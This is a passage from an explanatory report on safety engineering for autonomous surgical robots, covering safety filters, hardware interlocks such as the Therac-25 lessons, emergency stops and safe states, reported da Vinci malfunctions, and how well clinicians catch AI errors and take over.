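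If the tool starts 6 mm away and always approaches as fast as the filter allows, it will be about 3.5 mm away after one second and 2.2 mm away after three. In theory it never quite reaches the 2 mm margin. A larger *α* saves time but leaves less room for delay. A robot that updates its command ten times a second could cover the whole remaining distance to the margin in one step if *α* were 10, and cross the margin if *α* were higher.

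Moving anatomy also changes the limit on the robot's own motion. If the tool is 3 mm from an artery and breathing pushes the artery towards it at 3 mm/s, but the gap is allowed to close at no more than 1 mm/s, the robot has to retreat at 2 mm/s or faster, because holding still would break the limit.

The filter should come after anything else that changes the command. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied robots that average a person's command with the software's. Two safe commands can have an unsafe average. If the surgeon steers left around a vessel and the software steers right, the average goes straight through it. Guler and colleagues therefore filter the command after averaging. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, this reduced the time spent too close to obstacles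 without worsening task performance. They note that their solver satisfies the constraint only to within a numerical tolerance, so its guarantee is approximate.

### When the map is wrong

The filter calculates *h* from the robot's map of the patient, so its guarantee depends on the map's accuracy. Suppose the map places the artery 2 mm further away than it is. When the display reads 3 mm, the tool is really 1 mm from the artery and already inside the margin. The filter then lets the tool advance at 1 mm/s, when a correct map would have made it retreat at 1 mm/s or more.

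In this example the map error equals the margin, so the tool would keep moving closer to the artery wall without reaching it. If the error were 2.5 mm, the tool could stay within all of the filter's rules and still touch the artery about 0.7 seconds after the display read 3 mm.

A 2 mm error is realistic, since the kidney robot's average error in locating the tumour was about that size.

Designers can allow for map error by adding the largest plausible error to the safety margin. With a 2 mm margin and errors of up to 2 mm, the software should keep the displayed distance above 4 mm. Designers also have to allow for tracking error, the difference between the arm's commanded and actual motion. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* shrinks the safe set by an amount that depends on this error, and the filter for the industrial arm makes a similar allowance.

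However, a larger margin can keep the robot from reaching tissue the surgeon needs to remove, as when the tissue lies 3 mm from an artery and the margin is 4 mm. The designer can then improve the map, for example with ultrasound during the operation, or have the surgeon do that part by hand.

### A filter for a robot that learns

Safety filters are especially useful for robots that learn from data, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a "Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy" that puts a filter around a learned policy, the software that chooses the robot's next action.

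The system first learns how the instrument responds to commands. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network for this on 100 demonstrations of each task. The policy then proposes an action, and the filter finds the nearest action that satisfies two constraints:

- **Stay out of the no-go zone.** This is a sphere or cylinder that the researchers place in the workspace.
- **Stay near the demonstrations.** The network's predictions become unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the filter keeps the robot within a set distance of the states in its training data.

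The system also allows for errors in the network's predictions. Hu and colleagues measured the largest error in the predicted rate of motion, *E*, and the largest error in the predicted position. They then tightened the condition to:

predicted d*h*/d*t* − |slope of *h*| × *E* + *αh* ≥ 0

The action has to satisfy this condition at the worst position within the position error. In the artery example, if the speed could be wrong by 0.5 mm/s and the position by 0.2 mm, the approach limit at 3 mm falls from 1 mm/s to (3 − 0.2 − 2) − 0.5 = 0.3 mm/s. Uncertainty therefore shrinks the safe set, and the tool has to stop advancing at 2.7 mm instead of 2 mm.

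Hu and colleagues tested three policies in simulation: one that used reinforcement learning, one that imitated demonstrations and one that followed a path. They ran each combination of policy, task and no-go zone 60 times. The table shows some of the best and worst results. A "clean success" means the robot finished the task without touching the no-go zone.

| Task and zone | Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Clean success without filter | Clean success with filter |
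| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a needle, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle, cylinder | Imitation | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | Imitation | 75% | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Move a block between pegs, sphere | Imitation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Reach a needle, cylinder | Path following | 92% | 17% | 8% | 27% |

With the filter, the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions in any of the eight combinations of task and zone. Across all three policies, 15 of the 24 filtered combinations had no collisions, and the other nine had collision rates of 2% to 18%.

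Those collisions occurred even though the method has "guaranteed" in its name. Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe will remain safe, but the proof assumes that the network's errors never exceed the measured bounds and that time is continuous, while a real controller works in steps. Raising the rate constant from 5 to 25 let the robot go closer to the zone, cutting the average margin from 9.9 cm to 4.8 cm. They warn that high values may leave the robot too little control to make up for delays or model errors.

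The system also ran on a real da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot. The robot had to pick up a needle or gauze with a no-go zone in the way. It entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. This is encouraging, but zero violations in ten trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

In another test, the robot was cutting along a path on an artificial lung and left the path to avoid a no-go zone representing blood vessels. In a patient, this detour would protect the vessels but might cut into the tumour. A cutting robot should probably stop and request a new plan if the filter moves it more than a small distance from the approved path.

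The no-go zones were fixed shapes that the researchers positioned themselves. The system allows for uncertainty in how the robot moves but not in where the artery is, so it would not correct the 2 mm map error. Hu and colleagues plan to detect no-go zones with cameras, which would make the map's accuracy much more important.

### Robots that get stuck

A filter can keep a robot safe but also prevent it from finishing its task. When the imitation policy tried to pick up a needle near a cylinder, it collided in 5% of filtered runs and succeeded cleanly in 12%. So in most runs it neither collided nor finished the task properly. Hu and colleagues don't explain why, but the robot may have gotten stuck.

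Suppose the target is directly behind the artery and the planner always steers the tool straight at the target. As the tool nears the margin, the filter removes the motion towards the artery. The planner's commands include no sideways motion, so the tool stops at the margin and stays there.

Chen and colleagues explain that a filter can create such false resting points even when the original controller would always reach its target. The filter can also make a robot circle indefinitely or drift away without limit. If a false resting point is unstable, a small nudge will send the robot around the obstacle, but if it is stable, the robot will return to it. When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, one unstable false resting point may be the best a designer can achieve.

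Chen and colleagues propose tuning the controller and the filter together. In their simulations of obstacle avoidance, this removed stable false resting points while keeping the robot in the safe set. However, their method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and surgical robots working in soft tissue rarely fit that description.

A medical robot should measure its progress. If the safety filter has been changing the robot's commands for several seconds and the tool is no nearer its target, the robot should ask for a new plan or hand over control. Designers can make this happen less often by giving the planner the filter's map of forbidden regions, so that it plans around them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger safe set can make a filter less restrictive, but that the filter's design also affects how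 often it intervenes.

### Limits on force

Position limits don't stop a robot from pressing too hard in a permitted place, where a gripper can still tear bowel. The same kind of filter can limit force, and Guler and colleagues mention earlier work that does this in robotic surgery.

Suppose the limit is 5 newtons, so *h* = 5 − *F*, where *F* is the measured force. If the tissue's resistance rises by *k* newtons for each millimetre the tool presses in, the tool may advance at no more than *α*(5 − *F*)/*k* millimetres per second. With *α* = 1 and *k* = 1, a tool pressing with 3 newtons may advance at up to 2 mm/s.

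This limit is less sensitive to some mistakes than a forbidden region is. If the tissue is twice as stiff as the software assumes, the force rises twice as fast, but the permitted speed still falls to zero at 5 newtons. A wrong force reading is more serious, because a sensor that reads 2 newtons too low lets the tool press with 7 newtons. In keyhole surgery, a sensor high on the arm also picks up friction where the instrument passes through the body wall, so a sensor near the tip is better.

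A force limit does little to make a blade safe, because a sharp blade can cut an artery with very little force, so cutting tools need good position limits. Tools that grip or pull also need force limits.

### Why some limits belong in hardware

Software can enforce complicated limits, but a fault in it can remove them. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

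The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine in a safe configuration. The manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of these protections.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She noticed and corrected the entry within about 8 seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the software registered the correction and another did not, so parts of the machine were set up for different treatments. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

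The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose much lower than prescribed, because the overdose had overwhelmed the radiation sensors. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed one key to continue, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. A second patient at the hospital died after the same fault caused an overdose on 11 April.

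A physicist in Chicago later found that the Therac-20 had the same software fault that killed people on the Therac-25. Whenever new students used the Therac-20, their unusual ways of editing the settings blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. The fault was only a nuisance on that machine because independent circuits kept the beam off.

Correcting the fault would not have been enough. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug," and in January 1987 a different one caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL's changes included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whereas the old system had needed three high readings and about 0.3 seconds.

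AECL's safety analysis had missed this. It left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

Hardware can enforce only some limits. It suits simple ones that are the same for every patient, such as the maximum motor current, the maximum speed of an arm or the maximum energy in one pulse. Software is better for limits that depend on the stage of the operation or on the patient's anatomy, such as how close a tool may come to an artery. A robot can have both, with a hardware limit loose enough for all normal work and a tighter software limit inside it.

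The hardware also has to be independent of the software and sensors it backs up. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson noted that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A backup that relies on the same sensor as the software can fail too, as the overwhelmed sensors in Tyler suggest. Even independent hardware won't correct a badly chosen limit. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in what the designers asked the software to do, such as a forgotten condition, rather than from coding errors.

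### Stops that need a reset

The operator in Tyler could restart the beam with one key because the machine classed the fault as minor and only paused treatment. AECL's first plan for correcting the machine changed 64 types of malfunction from pausing treatment to fully suspending it. It also added a shutdown circuit that only administrative staff could reset.

Engineers call a stop "latched" if it stays in force until someone resets it. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, give a simple formula for one. RoboAssist is a humanoid robot that fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon. Jia and colleagues tested it in simulated operations without patients. A separate monitor watches for abnormal force, joints that move too fast and joints that keep shaking. Its stop follows this rule:

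stopped now = fault now OR (stopped before AND no reset)

The robot stays stopped after a fault disappears. A reset works only if the fault has gone, because a fault that is still present triggers the stop again.

The monitor overrides two other protections. One slows the robot as it walks towards the surgeon's working area and stops it at the edge. The other moves the robot away if a vision-language model detects a risky movement during a handover.

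Jia and colleagues tested the force monitor in five trials where the cameras could not see the hazard. The robot responded protectively in all five with the monitor on, but in 40% of trials with it off. The monitor responded to an abnormal force in about 0.02 seconds on average, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds to respond to a visual hazard. At a hypothetical 50 mm/s, a hand would travel 1 mm in the first case and 240 mm in the second. The two measurements started from different events, and five trials are very few, but the gap in speed is large enough to matter. A slow model should not be the only protection against a collision. However, the force monitor usually can't respond until the robot has touched something.

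Latched stops can also become a nuisance. *Early clinical evaluation of the Hugo robotic-assisted surgery (RAS)* describes prostate operations in which frequent alarms froze the instruments until the surgeon acknowledged the error on a touchpad, often because two arms were close together or had bumped gently. If most stops have harmless causes, surgeons may learn to clear them without checking the cause, as the operator in Tyler did.

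Resetting the robot after a stop should take more effort when the danger is greater. A one-touch reset is reasonable after two robot arms bump gently outside the patient. After an unexplained force inside the patient, the robot should show what triggered the stop and require someone to check the instrument before the reset.

### Choosing a safe state

A surgical robot's safe state, the condition it goes to when it stops, has to suit what it is doing. The emergency stop on a factory robot usually cuts the power and leaves the arm where it is, but a surgical robot may be holding an artery closed when it has to stop.

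| Response | When it helps | When it harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold still | The jaws are closing a bleeding vessel | The patient's breathing pushes tissue against a rigid tool, or the arm blocks the surgeon's way to the bleeding |
| Withdraw | The tool is empty and its way out is clear | The jaws still hold tissue, or a vessel lies along the way out |
| Release | The tool is pulling on tissue that may tear | The jaws are the only thing stopping the bleeding, or the tissue falls back and hides it |

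No single response is right at every stage of an operation, so the robot needs a safe state for each one. Before each step, the software could store what the robot should do if it stops during that step. For example, an empty tool might withdraw along the path it came in on, while a tool gripping tissue might keep its grip but stop pulling.

Switching off the cutting energy is usually right, but a tool that stops halfway through heat-sealing a vessel may leave it open. Surgical staplers, which seal and cut tissue in one action, have a similar problem. *Robotic stapler use* lists patients who needed a blood transfusion or another operation after a robotic stapler failed to cut or to form a complete line of staples. These were malfunctions, not emergency stops, but they show how dangerous a half-finished action can be. Robots should do their checks before starting such an action, and then usually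 finish it.

The safe state also has to work without power. An arm with brakes that lock when the power fails will hold still, but a vacuum gripper may let go, whatever the designer intended.

Surgical robots sometimes lose power during operations. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes 15 problems during chest operations with da Vinci Xi robots from 2018 to 2022. In two cases the robot stopped suddenly, once because someone had unplugged the power cable and once because it detected an abnormal current when a doctor used an electric scalpel. None of the 15 patients had a complication during surgery. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a Brazilian nurse recalled removing the robot from a patient after a power failure. The robot had restarted, but the surgeon switched to open surgery because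 it might be unstable.

Someone also has to be able to free the patient if the robot can't. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, mentions stuck needle drivers and lost communication between the surgeon's console and the arms. Instruments need a manual release that staff can reach in case the jaws stick closed on tissue. The review recommends that teams agree in advance on how to handle faults and switch to another method.

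Stopping is usually easier for robots that cut bone, because the cutter can stop and lift away, and the surgeon can often finish with hand tools. Being able to finish by hand matters because hardware can fail during surgery. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers 546 events from FDA reports on hip replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery.

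### Reported da Vinci malfunctions

The largest set of evidence on what happens after a surgical robot stops dates from 2000 to 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received in those years, mostly about da Vinci systems. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still calls this the most comprehensive data on such events.

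The reports don't establish that the robot caused each death. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports from before 2013 and found that half listed the inherent risks or complications of surgery as the cause.

The two most relevant types of malfunction here are system errors and unintended operation. In a system error, the robot detects a fault that it can't correct and stops. The surgical team can clear a recoverable error with a manual reset, but a non-recoverable one ends the robotic part of the operation. Unintended operation includes instruments that move without a command, don't work, or go unrecognised by the robot.

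| | System errors | Unintended operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 536 | 1,078 |
| Filed as an injury | 23 | 52 |
| Filed as a death | 1 | 2 |
| Team restarted the robot | 43.1% | 2.9% |
| Team switched to surgery without the robot | 61.6% | 8.6% |
| Team rescheduled the operation | 24.8% | 1.9% |

The percentages for system errors add up to more than 100% because a team could, for example, restart the robot and then switch methods anyway.

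About 4.5% of the reports of system errors involved an injury or death, compared with 5.0% for unintended operation. So in these reports, stopping was linked to harm almost as often as unintended operation was. This is weak evidence, because the categories overlap, the malfunction may not have caused the harm, and hospitals may be more likely to report a stop if it led to trouble. But it suggests that designers shouldn't treat stopping as harmless.

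System errors were reported about once for every 3,300 operations, but the true rate is probably higher. Individual hospitals found malfunctions of all kinds in about 3% of operations on average, over six times the rate in the FDA data. The robots have changed since 2013, so neither figure is a good estimate for current models.

One of the reports describes how a stop can lead to an injury. An electronic component failed during a chest operation and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon carried on, moving the robot's camera by hand, rather than switching to another method. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that was keeping the surgical space open, and an injury followed. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame the failed part, poor training and troubleshooting procedures, and possibly the surgeon's decision to continue.

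## Whether clinicians catch the robot's errors and can take over

Hard limits and automatic stops work even when nobody is watching the robot, but an approval step protects the patient only if the supervisor rejects bad proposals. A robot that stops partway through an operation also needs someone who can finish it. Researchers haven't studied either ability enough, and their results don't justify much confidence in the supervisor.

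### Accepting wrong suggestions

In a 2026 experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested whether surgeons notice bad advice. They showed 19 surgeons overlays suggesting where to cut, using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. No real AI system produced the overlays, and some were wrong. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

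The surgeons caught 39.4% of the errors, close to the 40% assumed in the earlier rule for when a robot should ask. They also rejected 23.1% of the good suggestions. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, to a supervisor who performs as these surgeons did. The supervisor would stop about 20 of the wrong proposals and let about 30 through. Errors would fall from 5% of all proposals to about 4% of those that go ahead, and the supervisor would reject about 11 good proposals for every wrong one they stopped.

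With only 71 wrong suggestions, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 51%, and the range is probably wider because each surgeon judged several frames. The percentages also imply that about 3 in 10 suggestions were wrong. A robot used on patients should be wrong much less often, so surgeons might check it less carefully.

Surgeons might catch more errors in a real operation than in still frames, because they can pull the tissue aside, watch it move and remember what the anatomy looked like a minute earlier. But bleeding and time pressure might make errors harder to catch. A mock system also can't show how trust changes with experience. After months with the same software, surgeons might learn where it fails, or they might stop checking it.

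Accepting a wrong suggestion also isn't proof of automation bias, because the surgeon might have chosen the same wrong place without any advice. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (reviewed in Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) handles this better by comparing readers' accuracy with right and wrong advice. Readers graded how suspicious each image looked, with help from software that was deliberately set to suggest some wrong grades. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the software was right, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones, from roughly 80% with correct advice.

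Experience helped, but not enough to make an expert a reliable check. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm from bad advice, since good advice may have raised the readers' accuracy above their unaided level.

AI advice can still do more good than harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 knee ligament cases. With AI support, their error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 percentage points. The clinicians did better because the AI was usually right, so a designer shouldn't count that benefit twice by also assuming that clinicians will catch the AI's mistakes.

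All these experiments measured what happens when a machine gives wrong advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* also describes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. These errors are a risk with a robot that requests help only when its confidence is low, because its supervisor may come to assume that everything is fine whenever there is no request.

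### Dismissing warnings

Clinicians who prescribe drugs by computer seem to have the opposite problem, because they override most of the software's warnings about allergies, interactions and doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

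How often overrides were appropriate varied with the type of alert. In every study that assessed allergy overrides, reviewers judged at least 63.4% of them appropriate, and a common reason for overriding was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For drug interactions, the figure ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

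In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) show that a clinician can be right about most overrides and still miss most of the alerts that matter. They reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department and found that only 28 were relevant to the patient.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
| --- | --- | --- |
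| Relevant alert | 13, rightly | 15, wrongly |
| Irrelevant alert | 8, wrongly | 340, rightly |

The reviewers couldn't judge the doctor's response in the other six cases. Of the 355 overrides, 96% were appropriate, but the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). Park and colleagues chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so other alerts may be more useful. Their reviewers agreed only fairly well on whether the doctors had responded appropriately.

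Park and colleagues also found that computer logs can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. Going by the logs, doctors had heeded 182 of the alerts, but in most of these cases the doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. This makes low override rates hard to interpret. For example, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports, from system records, that physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode only about 22% to 29% of alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The first hospital system may have had better alerts, or its records may have missed repeat orders.

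Users also rarely act on warnings from infusion pumps, which nurses usually program. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. Users overrode 96.4% of the warnings that the pumps let them override, and changed the settings after only about 1 in 28. The study did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, a medical device company.

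Hard limits on the same pumps produced about 8% of the alerts but 68% of the cases in which an alert changed the infusion. This comparison overstates the benefit of hard limits, because a user who hits one has to change something whether or not the original setting was dangerous.

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) counted 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum dose in newborn intensive care, some by a factor of 7 to 29. Of the 20 hard stops they reviewed individually, 15 were real discrepancies and the other 5 may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Staff in the same unit overrode 79% of the warnings about doses above a soft maximum.

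### How one flood of requests causes both errors

Surgeons who accept bad suggestions and doctors who ignore good warnings may both be choosing the fastest way to get on with their work, which is to approve a request or dismiss an alert.

Responding without checking is also usually correct. A doctor in Seoul who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 93% of the time. If 99% of a robot's plans are right, a surgeon who approves them all without looking will be right 99% of the time. Careful checking rarely changes the outcome, so people get little reward for it, and they may go months without learning what they missed.

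The same surgeon could make both errors within a few seconds. Suppose a robot warns that the tissue has moved, then asks the surgeon to approve its next cut. A surgeon who has seen the warning twenty times that morning might dismiss it and approve the cut, even though the warning was the reason to refuse. A designer who sees only what the surgeon clicked might conclude that the surgeon distrusts the warnings and trusts the plans.

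The number of alerts isn't the only reason clinicians dismiss them. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, so a lighter caseload may not help much if each patient still produces as many. Alerts also come in clusters, and in Melton and colleagues' study one baby accounted for 75% of a month's alerts. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Some reported no fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so a hospital that only asks staff how tired they are of them could miss the problem.

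An overall override or approval rate therefore says little about supervision unless somebody establishes afterwards which proposals were wrong.

### What taking over involves

To take over, a supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to step in, stop the robot, and then either take control of the instruments or move the robot out of the way. Rejecting a plan is easier because the robot hasn't started moving.

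A robot can help clinicians catch its errors by alerting them when it may need help. Otherwise, someone has to watch constantly and predict what the robot will do next, according to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The paper tested such alerts on a da Vinci Research Kit handling soft tissue. The robot's uncertainty determined when it should call a person, so the method doesn't help when the robot is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

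Experience can lead supervisors to step in later. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot remotely in four scenarios. Novices stepped in at obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. People with more experience waited until closer to the point of failure because they knew that the robot often recovered by itself. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but when failure could mean injuring an artery, it uses up time the supervisor may need.

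No one appears to have published how long a surgeon needs to take over from an autonomous robot. Nagy and Haidegger noted in 2022 that researchers rarely assess handovers in this field, although time is the most important factor in them. Designers have to borrow figures from elsewhere:

- **Cars.** *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how quickly drivers take control from automated cars. The Engineer reports on simulator tests at Southampton University with 26 drivers who were in no hurry.
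- **Factories.** In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), one experienced operator took over an industrial robot 20 times, using a handle that transmits force.
- **Operating theatres.** Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, had six teams respond to a simulated cardiac arrest during an operation with a surgeon-controlled robot. Before starting chest compressions, the teams normally had to undock the robot, which means disconnecting it from the patient and moving it away.

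| Setting | What the researchers timed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, various conditions | Taking control | 2.72 s on average; study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Cars, no urgency | Taking control | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| Industrial robot | From stopping the robot to controlling it by hand | 3 to 10 s |
| Simulated cardiac arrest | From the arrest to the start of undocking | 12.8 s on average |
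| Simulated cardiac arrest | Undocking | 20.8 s for da Vinci, 41.0 s for Hugo |
| Simulated cardiac arrest | From the arrest to the first chest compression | 45.6 s on average |

The kidney robot's needle would cross its 6 mm margin in 3 seconds. A supervisor as fast as the average driver would take control after the needle had moved 5.4 mm, and the industrial operator would usually be too late. But stopping a robot takes less time than taking control of it, so a supervisor can press a button and then take over while the robot holds still. The patient therefore has to be able to tolerate the safe state for as long as the takeover lasts, which could be most of a minute if the team has to undock the robot.

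A robot must also request help early enough for the clinician to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. The Southampton researchers advise designers to allow for the full range of takeover times, not just the average. If a surgeon might need 10 seconds to take over and the robot can't stop safely by itself, a robot moving a tool at 2 mm/s would have to request help while the tool was still 20 mm from the danger.

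After the robot stops, the supervisor has to direct a team. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) surveyed 52 experts, mostly surgeons and first assistants, who agreed on 37 statements about what to do. They agreed that the surgeon should declare the emergency aloud and say which arms to remove. If one arm is controlling a bleed, the team should repeat aloud that it stays, and nobody should remove it until something else controls the bleeding. A smaller majority, 82.9%, agreed that the surgeon should stop operating immediately even if the bleeding is not under control. Only 28 of the 52 experts worked in units with a formal protocol for emergency undocking.

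Practice helps teams respond much faster in an emergency. Hübler and colleagues' teams took 58.2 seconds on average to start chest compressions in their first simulation and 31.8 seconds in their third, which came without warning three to five months after the second. They started undocking the robot sooner, after 7.2 seconds instead of 18.5, and in most cases wasted less time afterwards, but the undocking itself was no faster. So the training mainly improved how they recognised the emergency and organised themselves. Six teams is a small sample, but *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a similar improvement, in which a series of 20 simulations cut the time to switch to open surgery by 55.2%.

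Takeovers during real surgery can go smoothly if capable people are beside the patient. During a remote operation in Brazil, a cable fault interrupted the surgeon's commands, and the bedside team finished the last 10 minutes or so without harm, according to *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*.

### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who rarely operates by hand may be slower or clumsier when they have to. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had started using such software routinely. In procedures without it, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the drop and suspected that overreliance on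 AI was partly to blame.

The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could therefore gain from the software overall even if its doctors do worse without it.

Losing manual skill would matter more with a surgical robot, because the surgeon has to take over exactly when the robot has failed, and probably in a difficult case. A colonoscopist using AI still steers the instrument, whereas a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot may not be practising the movements at all. This worry is plausible, but Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, say that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac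 surgery. They recommend testing surgeons without AI and simulating problems such as lost navigation, wrong prompts and a sudden change to open surgery.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to send clinicians fewer, more relevant requests. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' study, but 40% in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers practices that had screened out unimportant interaction alerts. Still, when experts reviewed 496 overrides by the doctors in those practices who overrode alerts most often, they judged only 68.2% of the overrides appropriate.

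Prescribers accepted alerts based on a patient's genes even more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with little change between 2020 and 2024. General surgeons accepted 83% of theirs and orthopaedic staff 69%, so surgical departments do use this remedy, though for prescribing rather than operating. None of these comparisons was a controlled trial, and the organisations differed in other ways.

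A system could also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee ligament study, the researchers estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test it on clinicians.

Telling clinicians that a machine may be wrong seems to do little by itself. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with AI training still followed a model's mistakes. A specific warning, such as a tumour edge drawn blurred where the robot is unsure, might work better than a general one. A robot that calls someone when it is unsure, as the da Vinci Research Kit did in bench tests, would be safer still.

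Clinicians can defer to an AI even after making their own judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's assessment. When they changed their grade, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Asking for the clinician's judgement first might still reduce deference, since people may defend an answer they have committed to, but the study can't show whether it did because no group saw the AI's answer first.

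When clinicians record their judgement before seeing the robot's, the robot can use any disagreement as a safety check. For example, the surgeon could mark the edge of a tumour before seeing the robot's version, and the robot could be programmed not to cut if the two differed by more than a few millimetres. This would take time, so it would be better done once at the start of an operation than before every cut.

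Morais and colleagues' experiment exposed surgeons to planted errors, but it measured their vigilance and did not try to improve it. Feedback might help more. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which cardiac surgeons rated language models' answers to complex cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, so the ratings they changed had mostly been too generous. It is unclear whether they would be stricter next time.

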